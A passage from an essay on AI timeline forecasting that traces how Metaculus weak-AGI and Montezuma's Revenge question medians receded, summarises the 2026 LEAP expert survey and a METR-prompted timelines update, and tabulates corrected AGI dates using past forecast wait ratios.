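3. It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
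4. It learns Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. A set of separate programs joined together would not count. The question resolves on the date when a qualifying system is first publicly described, after a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

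The fourth criterion was sensible in 2020, because Montezuma's Revenge was among the hardest Atari games for learning programs. It also excludes text-only systems. But developers have little commercial reason to run the test, so the forecast partly depends on whether anyone will bother to run it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question seems "resolved in spirit since 2020", when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared, and stays open because of this game. In a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. The limit of ten SAT exams could be just as big an obstacle, since a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten.

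When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, a date that passed without a qualifying system. In July 2025 the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from December 2025 to May 2030. The median was 19 April 2027 in August and 17 October 2027 at the end of October. It moved more than five months later in under four months, during a year when AI beat most forecasts.

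The question was still open then, and no developer is known to have since announced a system that meets all the criteria. Given how quickly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, a current model might well manage Montezuma's Revenge, but that game, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, keeps running while the player decides what to do.

A smaller question shows the receding date even more clearly. In Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), forecasters predict when a program will learn the game in under 30 minutes. In December 2024 the median forecast was 27 July 2025, seven or eight months away. By May 2025 it was 29 January 2026, between eight and nine months away. Only about 60 people had taken part, but they seem to have moved the date back while expecting nearly the same wait.

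Metaculus also has a stricter question about general AI that includes robotics. Its median was June 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. People often quote both questions as forecasts of "AGI", though their medians were almost six years apart in October 2025.

### Timelines at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest large survey, with LEAP forecasts from 20 April to 11 May. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

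The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median of 2047. The experts' 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that the panellists don't agree this century. Including it, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 forecasts.

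These answers predate the autumn's mathematics results and a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

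Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred at under 4%. Some of the people whose scenario had overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 therefore underestimated it with their model in 2026.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and that going from there to AI that beats experts at everything may require data from fields where it is slow to collect. This is a form of the objection that machines can practise games more easily than other tasks, and the game record contains no evidence against it. Others have moved toward the shorter dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also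 describes many sceptics.

### Correcting a forecast by a past ratio

One could try to use the game record directly. If similar forecasts in the past had a typical wait ratio r, the corrected wait is the predicted wait divided by r. LEAP's experts predicted 2050 in 2026, a wait of 24 years. Across all 24 game forecasts the median ratio was 0.74, so the corrected wait is 24 / 0.74, or about 32 years, which gives 2058. Other reference cases give very different answers:

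| Reference cases | Wait ratio | Corrected wait | Corrected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven game forecasts by researchers | 0.30 | 80 years | 2106 |
| *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 | 0.65 | 37 years | 2063 |
| All 24 game forecasts | 0.74 | 32 years | 2058 |
| Nine chess champion forecasts from 1989 onward | 1.1 | 22 years | 2048 |
| Four game forecasts of 20 years or more | 4.2 | 6 years | 2032 |
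| The 2024 survey on a famous mathematics problem | 15 | 1.6 years | 2028 |

There is an argument for using each row. Many of LEAP's experts are researchers, which favours the first one. But the researchers' ratio is low mainly because several of them made their forecasts decades before machines won, and nobody knows whether 2026 is decades before human-level AI. The ratio for all 24 forecasts seems the least arbitrary, but the median wait they predicted was only nine years, much shorter than 24 years.

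All four game forecasts of 20 years or more were too late, so comparing AI forecasts only with game forecasts of similar length suggests moving the AI dates earlier rather than later. The four were too late partly because every game in the table except bridge was won within 40 years of the forecast, which left a long forecast little room to be too early. If human-level AI turns out to be an exception like bridge, the four cases are misleading.

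The choice makes less difference to a short forecast. If Lifland and colleagues' milestone is a year away, a ratio of 0.74 moves it from late 2027 to early 2028, and a ratio of 0.30 moves it to early 2030. Uncorrected long forecasts may shift more from one survey to the next than any of the milder corrections would shift them. AI Impacts found that researchers' expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.
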